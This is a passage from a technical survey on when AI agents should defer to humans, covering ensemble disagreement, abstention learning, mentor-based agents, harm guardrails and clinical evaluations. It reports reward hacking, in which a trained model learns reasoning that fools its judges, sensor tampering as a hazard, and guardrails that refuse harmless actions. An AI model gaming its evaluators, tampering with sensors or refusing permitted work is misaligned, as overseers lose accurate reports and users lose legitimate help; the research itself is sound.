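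Their explanation is that ensembles disagree mainly near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Optimisation moves the outputs far from that boundary, to where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This makes reward models a harder test than the mazes, because optimisation is in effect a search for outputs that all the members misjudge in the same way.

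Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem in a formula. Suppose that $J$ judges score an answer, and that each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected variance between judges} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

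The shared error doesn't appear in the second expression. If $c$ and $u$ both have a variance of 1, going from 4 judges to 100 reduces the variance of the average's error only from 1.25 to 1.01, while the variance between judges rises from 0.75 to 0.99.

No calculation can extract the judges' shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, its scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that good. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting shared error requires an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions. In one of their audits, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using five judges instead of one still helped a little on school maths problems, raising the share of chosen answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points. No other way of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement,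 clearly beat the plain average.

Two other recent results seem more encouraging, but neither solves the problem of errors that the whole ensemble shares. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly averaging improves a reward estimate as the number of training runs grows. Averaging removes errors that vary from run to run, but by Afrin and Shihab's formula it can't remove an error that every run shares. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduced an agent's reward whenever its ensemble or a set of simulated human raters disagreed. This cut reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without achieving the real objective, by up to 93.6% in small simulated worlds. The method assumes that the error in the reward is small wherever disagreement is small, and a shared mistake violates that assumption.

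*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. The experimenters trained a language model on maths problems and rewarded it according to the judgements of several other models. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the answers were wrong.

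### Disagreement far from the training data

A deferral trigger matters most in unfamiliar situations, so it is useful to test whether disagreement still tracks error there. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests this on world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions. The main ensemble had five networks that predicted the movements of a simulated running robot.

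The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 when the robot behaved much as it had in the training data, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when it behaved randomly. In that case, a trigger based on disagreement would be no better than deferring at random. In a follow-up, the correlation weakened as the robot's starting situation or its later actions became less familiar.

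This isn't true of all world models. In two other families, the correlations across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations were 0.776 and 0.417. One possible reason is that the five networks in the main ensemble all used the same fixed image-recognition network, whereas the members of the other families trained separately. That would fit Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining, but the families differed in many other ways and Vakalis didn't isolate the cause.

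One obvious fix is to add a penalty for distance from the training data. Vakalis tried an equal mixture of disagreement and distance, which ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the first family and slightly worse in the other two. A designer therefore can't assume that a correction tuned on one type of model will help another.

### Training members to disagree

If ordinary training produces too little variety, the designer can ask for more. D'Angelo and Fortuin add a term that pushes the members of an ensemble apart. At each step, network $i$ changes its weights $w_i$ in the direction

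$$\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}$$

where the gradients are with respect to $w_i$, and $k$ is large when two networks are similar. The first term moves the network towards weights with a high posterior probability, and the second moves it away from its neighbours. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that with infinitely many members, the ensemble converges to the true posterior. This is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary deep ensemble has, although with ten members the sampling problem remains.

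Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so a second version of the method compares the members' predictions instead of their weights, but only on batches of training inputs. "Reach the green exit" and "go right" give identical predictions in every training maze, so the repulsion can't distinguish them.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) addresses this by using unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Its method trains several output layers, called heads, to fit the labelled training data while keeping their predictions on the unlabelled inputs as statistically independent as possible. In the maze example, the designers would supply some left-exit mazes without labelling the correct turn. One head could then learn to follow the exit and another to go right. The designers would then label the inputs where the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most of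 them right.

This can find a dissenting hypothesis that random draws would almost always miss, but the amount of disagreement no longer reflects the posterior. Two heads that contradict each other give a mutual information of 1 bit, whether the dissenting hypothesis has a posterior weight of 50% or one in a million. The heads might also differ over something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls. So the method is better suited to finding candidate hypotheses than to deciding how much weight to give them. It also requires the designers to have examples of the new situation before deployment.

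### When no hypothesis is true

All of these repairs are meant to give a better sample of the hypotheses the model can represent, but the true hypothesis may not be among them. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to follow a painted arrow, which pointed to the green exit on the right in every training maze. The agent considers only "reach the green exit" and "go right". In a new maze, the exit is on the right but the arrow points left. Going right is best under both hypotheses, so every measure of disagreement is zero, even with an exact posterior, and the agent goes the wrong way without deferring.

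A network can make the same kind of error even if it can represent the true function. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillated rapidly on one side, where the data had almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, made all the members smooth over the oscillations in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, and its estimate of the noise wrongly included its own error.

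This happens because each member also learns the variance of the outcome from the gaps between its predictions and the data. Suppose a type of maze takes 30 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and every member predicts 20. The learned variance will be about $10^2 + 3^2 = 109$, all of which counts as aleatoric, and the epistemic variance will be zero. A trigger based on total variance would at least fire here, but it wouldn't in the arrow maze, because the agent has no data from such mazes to show that its predictions are wrong.

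The model of the evidence can be wrong too. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of AI agents should use Bayesian reasoning to decide when to call a tool or ask a human, but they warn that repeated calls can give correlated evidence. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and asks the same language model five times what the designers wanted. Each answer favours "go right" by 4 to 1. If the agent treats the answers as independent, the odds become $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, and mutual information in the left-exit maze falls to 0.011 bits, so the agent doesn't ask the designers. If the five answers just repeat each other, the odds should be 4 to 1 and the mutual information 0.72 bits.

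Papamarkou and colleagues suggest tempering, which raises each likelihood to a power below 1 so that the evidence counts for less. A power of one fifth gives the correct odds in this example. They also suggest recalibrating against measured outcomes and passing the decision to someone else when the posterior's confidence is fragile. Tempering can keep the probability of a dissenting hypothesis from becoming negligible, but it can't add a hypothesis that the model left out.

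A designer could try to cover the gap by adding a hypothesis that stands for "something else". If it predicts 50/50 in every maze, its odds halve with each ordinary maze that the other hypotheses predict correctly, and after 20 such mazes they have fallen by a factor of about a million. To keep its weight, it has to make the same predictions as the other hypotheses in familiar mazes and predict 50/50 only in unfamiliar ones. With a weight of 5%, it would then raise mutual information in the arrow maze from zero to 0.12 bits, which is above a threshold of 0.1 bits.

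But this requires a separate way to recognise unfamiliar mazes, and disagreement is a poor choice for that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) warns that ensembles and Bayesian methods get worse at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones as the amount of familiar data grows. It recommends directly estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

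## Should the model act only when every plausible hypothesis agrees?

Unlike a mutual information or variance trigger, a unanimity rule makes the agent ask instead of acting whenever any plausible hypothesis disagrees, however little weight that hypothesis has. If the plausible set contains the true hypothesis, every action the agent does take is right. The agent asks more questions under this rule, and how many more depends on which hypotheses the designer counts as plausible.

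### Never making a mistake

The strictest unanimity rule does not use weights. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework, in which a learner may abstain a limited number of times but may never give a wrong answer, and sees the correct label only when it abstains. Balsubramani (2015) surveys the results in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*.

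The basic algorithm needs a finite list of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite answer to every input. The learner keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every label so far. If they all give the same answer to a new input, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains, sees the label and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. The labels never contradict the true hypothesis, so the learner never deletes it, and any unanimous answer is correct. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with $N$ hypotheses abstains at most $N - 1$ times.

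With two candidate goals, the agent in the left-exit maze asks once, whatever their weights. If the weights are 99% and 1%, a wrong turn loses 1 and a question loses 0.2, the answer reduces expected loss by only 0.01 in this maze, as calculated earlier. But the agent can use the same answer in every later left-exit maze, so asking lowers its total expected loss if it will meet more than 20 of them. A trigger that scores each maze separately leaves out this benefit.

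But the limit of $N - 1$ can be very large. In an example adapted from Balsubramani, there are 1,024 kinds of maze, exactly one kind contains a trap, and each hypothesis names a different kind as the one with the trap. An agent that always assumes there is no trap makes at most one mistake. A KWIK agent has to ask about every new kind, because each new kind contains the trap according to one of the remaining hypotheses, and in the worst case it asks 1,023 times. The total loss from these questions is about 205, so they are worthwhile only if the trap would cause a greater loss.

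If the hypotheses start with equal weights, an agent with a mutual information threshold of 0.1 bits would not ask at first, because the first kind of maze scores only 0.011 bits. Assuming the agent sees what happens when it acts, it would start asking once it had narrowed the list to about 77 kinds. By then, there would be a 92% chance that it had already fallen into the trap.

Balsubramani also describes a relaxed algorithm that goes with the majority of the version space when the minority is small enough. If the designer allows up to $k$ mistakes, the learner abstains at most

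$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}$$

times. For 1,024 hypotheses, allowing one mistake reduces the limit from 1,023 abstentions to 64, and allowing two reduces it to about 30. Most of the price of strict unanimity therefore comes from ruling out the first mistake. That saving is useless if the first mistake is fatal.

When outcomes are noisy, the learner instead must give a probability within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and may fail with a small overall probability $\delta$. To learn how a lock is biased, it abstains for a fixed number of observations and then predicts the observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 observations are enough to estimate the probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

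### Asking in proportion to the expected information

A series of papers by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and co-authors studies agents that can hand control to a mentor, who may be human. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains why an agent might need one. It proves, under a mild assumption, that an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Such an agent will eventually destroy itself if it remains able to, so it is safer to leave the exploring to a mentor.

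Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the simplest rule for when to hand over. The agent has hypotheses about both its environment and the mentor's behaviour. Before each episode, it calculates the expected information gain, $\mathrm{IG}$, which is how far its posterior would move on average if the mentor controlled the episode. This is the mutual information between the hypotheses and everything that would happen in that episode. The agent then hands over with probability

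$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

Deferrals die out because there is only a finite amount to learn. The mentor takes over with probability $p$, so the expected information from an episode is at least $p \times \mathrm{IG}$. The rule implies that $\mathrm{IG}$ is at least $p/\eta$, so the expected information is at least $p^2/\eta$. The total over the agent's life can't exceed the entropy of its prior, $H_0$, and therefore

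$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big] \le \eta\,H_0$$

This expectation uses the agent's own beliefs. If the true environment and the true mentor policy have a joint prior weight of $w^*$, the expected sum under that true pair is at most $\eta H_0 / w^*$. A finite sum of squares forces the probability of asking, $p$, towards zero, but the agent may still ask infinitely often. For example, the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares, but an agent that used them would keep asking forever, more and more rarely.

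A similar argument bounds the expected number of questions under an ordinary threshold trigger. If the agent asks only when mutual information exceeds 0.1 bits, and each reply reveals the outcome, then each question yields at least 0.1 bits on average. An agent with 1 bit of prior entropy therefore expects to ask at most ten questions.

Randomness gives a low-weight hypothesis some influence that it would not have under a threshold. In the left-exit maze with weights of 99% and 1%, the information gain is 0.081 bits, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 bits would never ask. An agent that asks at random, with $\eta$ at 0.5 per bit, asks 4% of the time. If it keeps meeting such mazes and learns nothing from its own choices, it will first ask, on average, in the 25th, and the answer will show which hypothesis is true. If the low-weight hypothesis is true, the agent will have taken about 24 wrong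 turns by then.

The 2020 paper has a more elaborate version called Mentee, for an agent whose experience isn't divided into episodes. Mentee estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on, and gives less weight to longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and that its long-run performance at least matches the mentor's. They tested it on a simulated grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three agents that explored on their own.

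These results concern the agent's long-run reward and how often it defers. They don't guarantee that any particular action is safe, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. When Mentee isn't deferring, it maximises its weighted average reward over all the hypotheses. A hypothesis with a weight of 1% therefore has little effect on what Mentee does, unless that hypothesis predicts a very large loss.

### Keeping every policy above a cut-off

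In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give low-weight hypotheses far more influence. Their agent tries to imitate a mentor. Each hypothesis is a policy the mentor might be following, which assigns a probability to each action. The agent updates the hypotheses' weights only on actions that the mentor chose.

The agent ranks the policies by posterior weight, $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, and keeps the $n$th one if

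$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

For each action $a$, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives to $a$, and takes that action itself with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The agent uses the probability left over to ask the mentor:

$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\theta\ \text{kept}} p(a \mid \theta)$$

In the left-exit maze, suppose the mentor goes left with probability 1 under a policy with weight 0.99, and right with probability 1 under a policy with weight 0.01. The agent always keeps the policy with the highest weight. The two weights add up to 1, so it keeps the other only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01.

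| Cut-off | Policies kept | Lowest probability of left | Lowest probability of right | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.001$ | Both | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | Only the first | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The dissenting policy's weight matters only for whether the policy passes the cut-off. With $\alpha = 0.001$, if the weights were equal, the agent would be just as certain to ask.

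This rule doesn't make the agent ask when the mentor's choice is random but its probabilities are the same under every policy. If the mentor picks each of two doors half the time under both policies, the minimums are 50% and 50%, which leaves no probability for asking. If the mentor goes left 65% of the time under one policy and 35% under the other, both minimums are 35%, and the agent asks the remaining 30% of the time.

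The cut-off still depends on the prior. The intended goal with the ten-bit longer description had a weight just under 0.1%, so even the agent with $\alpha = 0.001$ would ignore it. A large $\alpha$ also works badly when the posterior is spread thinly. With 1,000 equally probable policies, the $n$th makes up $1/n$ of the running total, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps only an arbitrary 20 of them.

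The true policy stays in the kept set for the agent's entire life with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w^*$, where $w^*$ is now the true policy's prior weight. If $w^*$ is 0.01, this probability is at least 90% for $\alpha = 0.001$ and at least 99% for $\alpha = 0.0001$. While the true policy remains in the set, the agent is never more likely than the mentor to take any particular action.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that asking dies out. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions,

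$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t P(\text{ask at } t)^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w^*} + 12\Big)$$

For two actions, $w^* = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 4.8 trillion, so the theorem would allow the agent to ask trillions of questions. Another theorem limits the chance that the agent causes an event the mentor would be very unlikely to cause. With the same numbers, this limit is informative only if the event's probability under the mentor has thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

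The agent does much better in practice, at least in a toy example. It had to learn how a travel adviser picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million equally probable policies. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, it asked an average of 487 questions over 32,768 time steps, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

The two main weaknesses Cohen and colleagues name are that the true policy has to be on the list and that the designer has to set $\alpha$ well below that policy's prior weight without knowing which policy it is. They offer no general way to estimate that weight. They suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, since the true policy's weight could nearly double each time the mentor does something that half of the policies ruled out. But this helps only if the early cases distinguish the policies, and ordinary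 training mazes never distinguish them.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that, unlike an imitator, can do much better than its mentor. Its hypotheses are models of the world. It starts with the most probable model and adds the next most probable until the set covers a share $\beta$ of the posterior weight. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

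The agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero. In the left-exit maze with weights of 99% and 1%, suppose the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the 99% hypothesis and goes left. With $\beta = 0.995$, it considers both hypotheses and defers, because either turn could earn 0.

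This agent doesn't need its hypotheses to agree on the best action, as long as some action is acceptable under all of them. In the retailer example, the pessimistic plan is to ask for the product back, which is worth 2 whatever the retailer's priorities are. The agent might still defer occasionally, since a mentor might earn 5 with an immediate refund.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. Take any event $E$ that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. For the true model of the world, there is then a twin that is identical until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the data fit both equally well, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the twin, causing $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent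 does something else or defers. The agent therefore never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w^*}$$

where $w^*$ is the prior weight of the true model. The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

Fixed odds caused trouble in the mazes, but here they preserve the warning. The drawback is that every new event, good or bad, has a twin, so the agent is just as reluctant to be the first to do something beneficial.

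### A bound on the chance of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an agent's proposed action if it might be too dangerous. The true probability of harm depends on the true hypothesis $\theta^*$, which is unknown, so they look for an upper limit on it that the model can calculate.

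Their argument starts from the fact that the true hypothesis rarely loses most of its weight under Bayesian updating. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. They compare the reciprocal of the posterior weight to the price of a stock that can't rise on average. The chance that the price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise investors could profit by buying the stock and waiting.

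So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, $p(\theta^* \mid D)$ divided by $\delta\,p(\theta^*)$ is always at least 1. Multiplying the true chance of harm by this ratio can't make it smaller. Replacing the true hypothesis in the numerator with whichever hypothesis gives the largest product can't make it smaller either. This gives

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \theta^*) \le \sup_\theta \frac{p(\theta \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \theta)}{\delta\,p(\theta^*)}$$

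where the supremum, $\sup$, is the smallest number that none of the products exceeds.

This limit is often too high to be useful. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 1% and predicts harm with certainty, while the others predict none. The largest product in the numerator is then 0.01. If $\delta$ is 5% and the true hypothesis had a prior weight of 50%, the limit is 0.01/0.025, or 40%. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of only 1%, the limit is 2,000%, which doesn't constrain the probability of harm at all.

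A stronger result uses the same cut-off as the imitation rule. If

$$\alpha < \delta\,p(\theta^*)$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by any hypothesis that passes the cut-off. The reason is that the true hypothesis keeps a weight of at least $\delta\,p(\theta^*)$. This is more than $\alpha$, and the running total of weights is never more than 1, so the true hypothesis always passes. With $\delta$ at 5% and a prior weight of 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. If the true hypothesis is the one with ten extra bits, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005.

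A guardrail that uses the highest prediction ignores the weights of the hypotheses that pass the cut-off. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 1% passes and gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, while the others give it none. The average chance of harm is 0.01%, so a guardrail that allowed up to 0.1% would permit the action if it used the average but block it if it used the highest prediction.

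Bengio and colleagues describe a case where this protection could be especially valuable. Under one hypothesis, the harm signal in the data records whether harm occurred. Under another, it records only what the sensors reported. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work, so we can't tell from the data which is correct. With a small enough $\alpha$, both will very probably remain in the set. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block it before it happens.

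### How the rules compare

The table shows each rule applied to two hypotheses that flatly contradict each other, one with a weight of 99% and the other with a weight of 1%. Asking a question incurs a loss of 0.2. For the guardrail, the hypothesis with a weight of 1% predicts that harm is certain.

| Rule | Response to the 1% dissenter | Role of the prior | Frequency of asking | If the true hypothesis is missing |
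|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information above 0.1 bits | Acts | Score shrinks with the dissenter's weight | At most ten questions expected per bit of prior entropy | Acts wherever the listed hypotheses agree |
| Expected regret above 0.2 | Acts unless a wrong turn has a loss above 20 | High losses can make up for a low weight | Rises with the stakes | Overlooks losses that no listed hypothesis predicts |
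| Information gain, $\eta = 0.5$ per bit | Asks 4% of the time | Chance of asking shrinks with the dissenter's weight | Dies out | Asking still dies out, but performance may not match the mentor's |
| Version space | Always asks | None, once the list is fixed | At most $N - 1$ times | Can make unanimous mistakes |
| Imitation with cut-off $\alpha$ | Always asks if $\alpha \le 0.01$, otherwise never | Decides which policies pass | Dies out, but possibly very slowly | No guarantee |
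| Pessimistic agent | Always defers if $\beta \ge 0.99$, otherwise never | Decides which models count | Dies out, at an unknown rate | Plans for the worst listed world, which may be too mild |
| Harm guardrail with cut-off $\alpha$ | Rejects if $\alpha \le 0.01$ | $\alpha$ must be below $\delta\,p(\theta^*)$ | No limit on rejections | Can underestimate the harm |

None of the rules protects the agent from a mistake that all its hypotheses share, such as going right when the designers wanted it to follow the painted arrow. Balsubramani notes that demanding zero mistakes doesn't make sense if the class doesn't contain the true hypothesis. A version space can reveal the problem if the labels eventually rule out every hypothesis. But a KWIK learner receives labels only when its hypotheses disagree, so it would never learn that it should follow the arrow.

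Agreement among language models has the same weakness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, their unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that, on a set of medical questions, the models' final level of agreement ranked a correct consensus above an incorrect one 51.2% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

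A designer can drop the assumption that the truth is on the list by accepting a weaker guarantee. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, consider a learner that has $K$ experts, each with its own rule for when to abstain. Abstaining has a loss of $c$ and, unlike in KWIK, hides the correct label. They prove that over $T$ rounds the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

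$$\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T \ln K}$$

With 1,024 experts, 10,000 rounds and $c = 0.2$, this averages 0.038 per round. The result holds even if every expert is wrong, but the learner may then be wrong about as often as the best expert.

### One absurd hypothesis can block every action

The main objection to requiring unanimity is that it lets a bad hypothesis block action as easily as a good one. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that someone will be injured whenever the agent acts without human approval. It makes the same predictions as the others whenever a human is in charge, so its weight won't change even if the agent watches a human take a million turns. If that weight is 0.001 and the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.0005, the agent will never act alone. If the designer raises $\alpha$ to 0.005, the agent will ignore this absurd hypothesis, but it will also ignore any correct warning with the same weight.

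This is consistent with the theorems that deferral dies out, because those agents can't represent such a hypothesis. In Cohen and Hutter's models of the world, results depend on the action taken and not on whether the agent or the mentor chose it. The imitator has hypotheses only about what its mentor would do. The harm guardrail has no such restriction. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, noting that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful.

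In their simulation, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few options and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average predicted chance of harm, so considering the worst plausible hypothesis had no clear advantage in this test.

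Bengio and colleagues suggest one reply, which is that a mentor can refute many absurd hypotheses by example. If the mentor opens a door and nobody gets hurt, the agent can discard the hypothesis that opening doors is harmful. But demonstrations can't refute a hypothesis about what happens only when the agent acts alone. The designer has to exclude such hypotheses from the start or give them a very low prior weight, and either way must judge which warnings are absurd.

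Another reply is to require broad agreement instead of unanimity. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models, assuming that at least $s$ of them are safe but not knowing which. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is provably at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

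With $s = 1$ and a single round, the probability that the algorithm gives a particular answer is the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. This is the imitation rule applied to a fixed set of models. Kalai and colleagues note that when $s = 1$, an adversary who controls one model can force the system to abstain. Suppose two models always go left and a third always goes right. With $s = 1$, the system always abstains. With $s = 2$, each round has a 50% chance of producing "left" and no chance of producing "right", so over five rounds the system has a 97% chance of going left and otherwise abstains.

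The third model can no longer block the others, so its disagreement offers little protection. If it is the only safe one, the assumption behind $s = 2$ is false and the system will probably make the wrong choice. Relying on broad agreement makes more sense for separately built models, where a designer may have grounds for trusting most of them, than for hypotheses about goals, where only one may be right. Safe models may also assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, which makes the system abstain often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less by returning one of the rejected answers with probability one half after the last rejection. That would be a poor choice wherever a wrong answer does lasting damage.

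Cohen and Hutter reply informally that pessimism need not make an agent useless. An agent with $\beta$ at 99% can still exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and they think people very often miss such patterns. But their safety theorem may require far more pessimism. If the true model has a prior weight of 50% and its warning twin takes ten extra bits to describe, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires $\beta$ to be about 99.9995%. The agent could then rely only on patterns it was almost completely certain of, so the argument that it would outperform people is much weaker.

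## How well do these triggers perform in tests?

Researchers usually test a trigger by running the model on inputs with known answers. They sort the inputs by the trigger's score and let the model answer those with the lowest scores first. At each level of coverage (the share of inputs answered), they measure the selective risk, which is the average loss on the answered inputs. Plotting this risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Some researchers instead plot accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, where a larger area is better.

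The area is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold. But it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including ones no designer would use, such as answering only 5% of inputs.

### Why ordinary error can favour the wrong trigger

The result also depends on what counts as a loss. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty scores for language models, reports that most tests measure how well a score predicts whether an answer is correct. These tests count epistemic and aleatoric mistakes the same way.

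In the earlier set of 1,000 mazes (850 ordinary, 50 with the exit on the left and 100 with two doors), total entropy is high in both unusual kinds, but mutual information is high only in the left-exit mazes. This example assumes that the agent breaks ties at random.

| Trigger | Error at 95% coverage | Error at 85% coverage | Area under error curve | Regret at 95% coverage | Area under regret curve |
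|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 5.3% | 0% | 0.006 | 1.8% | 0.0020 |
| Mutual information | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 0% | 0.0006 |

Once the mutual information trigger has rejected the 50 left-exit mazes, all the others score zero. Any further rejections are random, so the error rate stays at 5.3%. Entropy also rejects the two-door mazes, which gives it a much smaller area under the error curve. But mutual information has the smaller area under the regret curve, because it rejects every maze in which knowing the goal would help before it rejects any others.

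An epistemic score can therefore do worse than other scores on a test based on ordinary error and still be the right trigger for asking about goals. Testing it on regret requires the true probabilities, which few datasets contain.

### Deferring on dangerous eye disease

Toure and Stephens compared ten triggers on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections and sorted them into four grades of severity. Grades 2 and 3 need treatment, so labelling one of these images as grade 0 or 1 is a dangerous mistake. The classifier was a Bayesian neural network, and they calculated each score using 30 draws from its approximate posterior. The test set had 7,948 images.

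Toure and Stephens's own trigger scored each label as described earlier, dividing the variance of its predicted probability by twice the mean. The model deferred when the larger of the scores for grades 2 and 3 was high. They report that this trigger reduced "selective risk" by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance.

Risk in these figures means the share of critical cases missed, rather than the ordinary error rate. It is the fraction of the grade 2 and 3 images kept by the model that it labelled as safe. The percentages compare areas under the curve for this risk, which were 0.285 for the new trigger, 0.436 for mutual information and 0.650 for variance. The variance trigger adds up the variances of grades 2 and 3 only, and it did worst of all ten. The usual variance measure, which covers all four grades, had an area of 0.457, so the new trigger's area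 is about 38% smaller.

The advantage is smaller at a threshold that a clinic might use. When the model handled 80% of the images, it missed 30.2% of the critical cases it kept with the new trigger and 33.9% with mutual information. This gap overstates the benefit to patients, because mutual information sent more of the test set's 1,777 critical cases to a doctor (33%, compared with 27% for the new trigger). The model therefore missed about 390 critical cases with the new trigger and about 401 with mutual information. If doctors correctly diagnosed every image they received, switching to the new trigger would mean about 11 fewer missed cases out of 1,777.

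Total uncertainty did better than the new trigger on ordinary error, as in the maze example. The area under the error curve was 0.126 for one minus the top label's probability, 0.127 for entropy and 0.143 for the new trigger.

The new trigger also used information about which grades are dangerous, which ordinary mutual information lacks. In a footnote, Toure and Stephens describe a version of mutual information with only two outcomes, safe and critical. Its area was 0.284, almost the same as their own score's, so mutual information did about as well as the new formula once it measured disagreement about whether the grade was safe or critical. They left this version out of the main comparison because it wasn't part of their framework and their calculation sometimes failed when the probability of "safe" was close to 0 or 1. Variance did badly on the critical grades partly because grade 3 had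 an average probability of only about 6%, which limits how large its variance can be.

### The same triggers with different posteriors

Toure and Stephens repeated the test with a dropout network and with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the area under the curve of missed critical cases, where lower is better. The confusion score, described earlier, responds to differences in how the hypotheses divide probability between a safe label and a dangerous one.

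| Trigger | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger score for grades 2 and 3 | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Confusion between safe and critical grades | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Variance, all grades | 0.457 | 0.364 | Not reported |
| Variance, grades 2 and 3 | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| Entropy of averaged prediction | 0.604 | 0.249 | Not reported |

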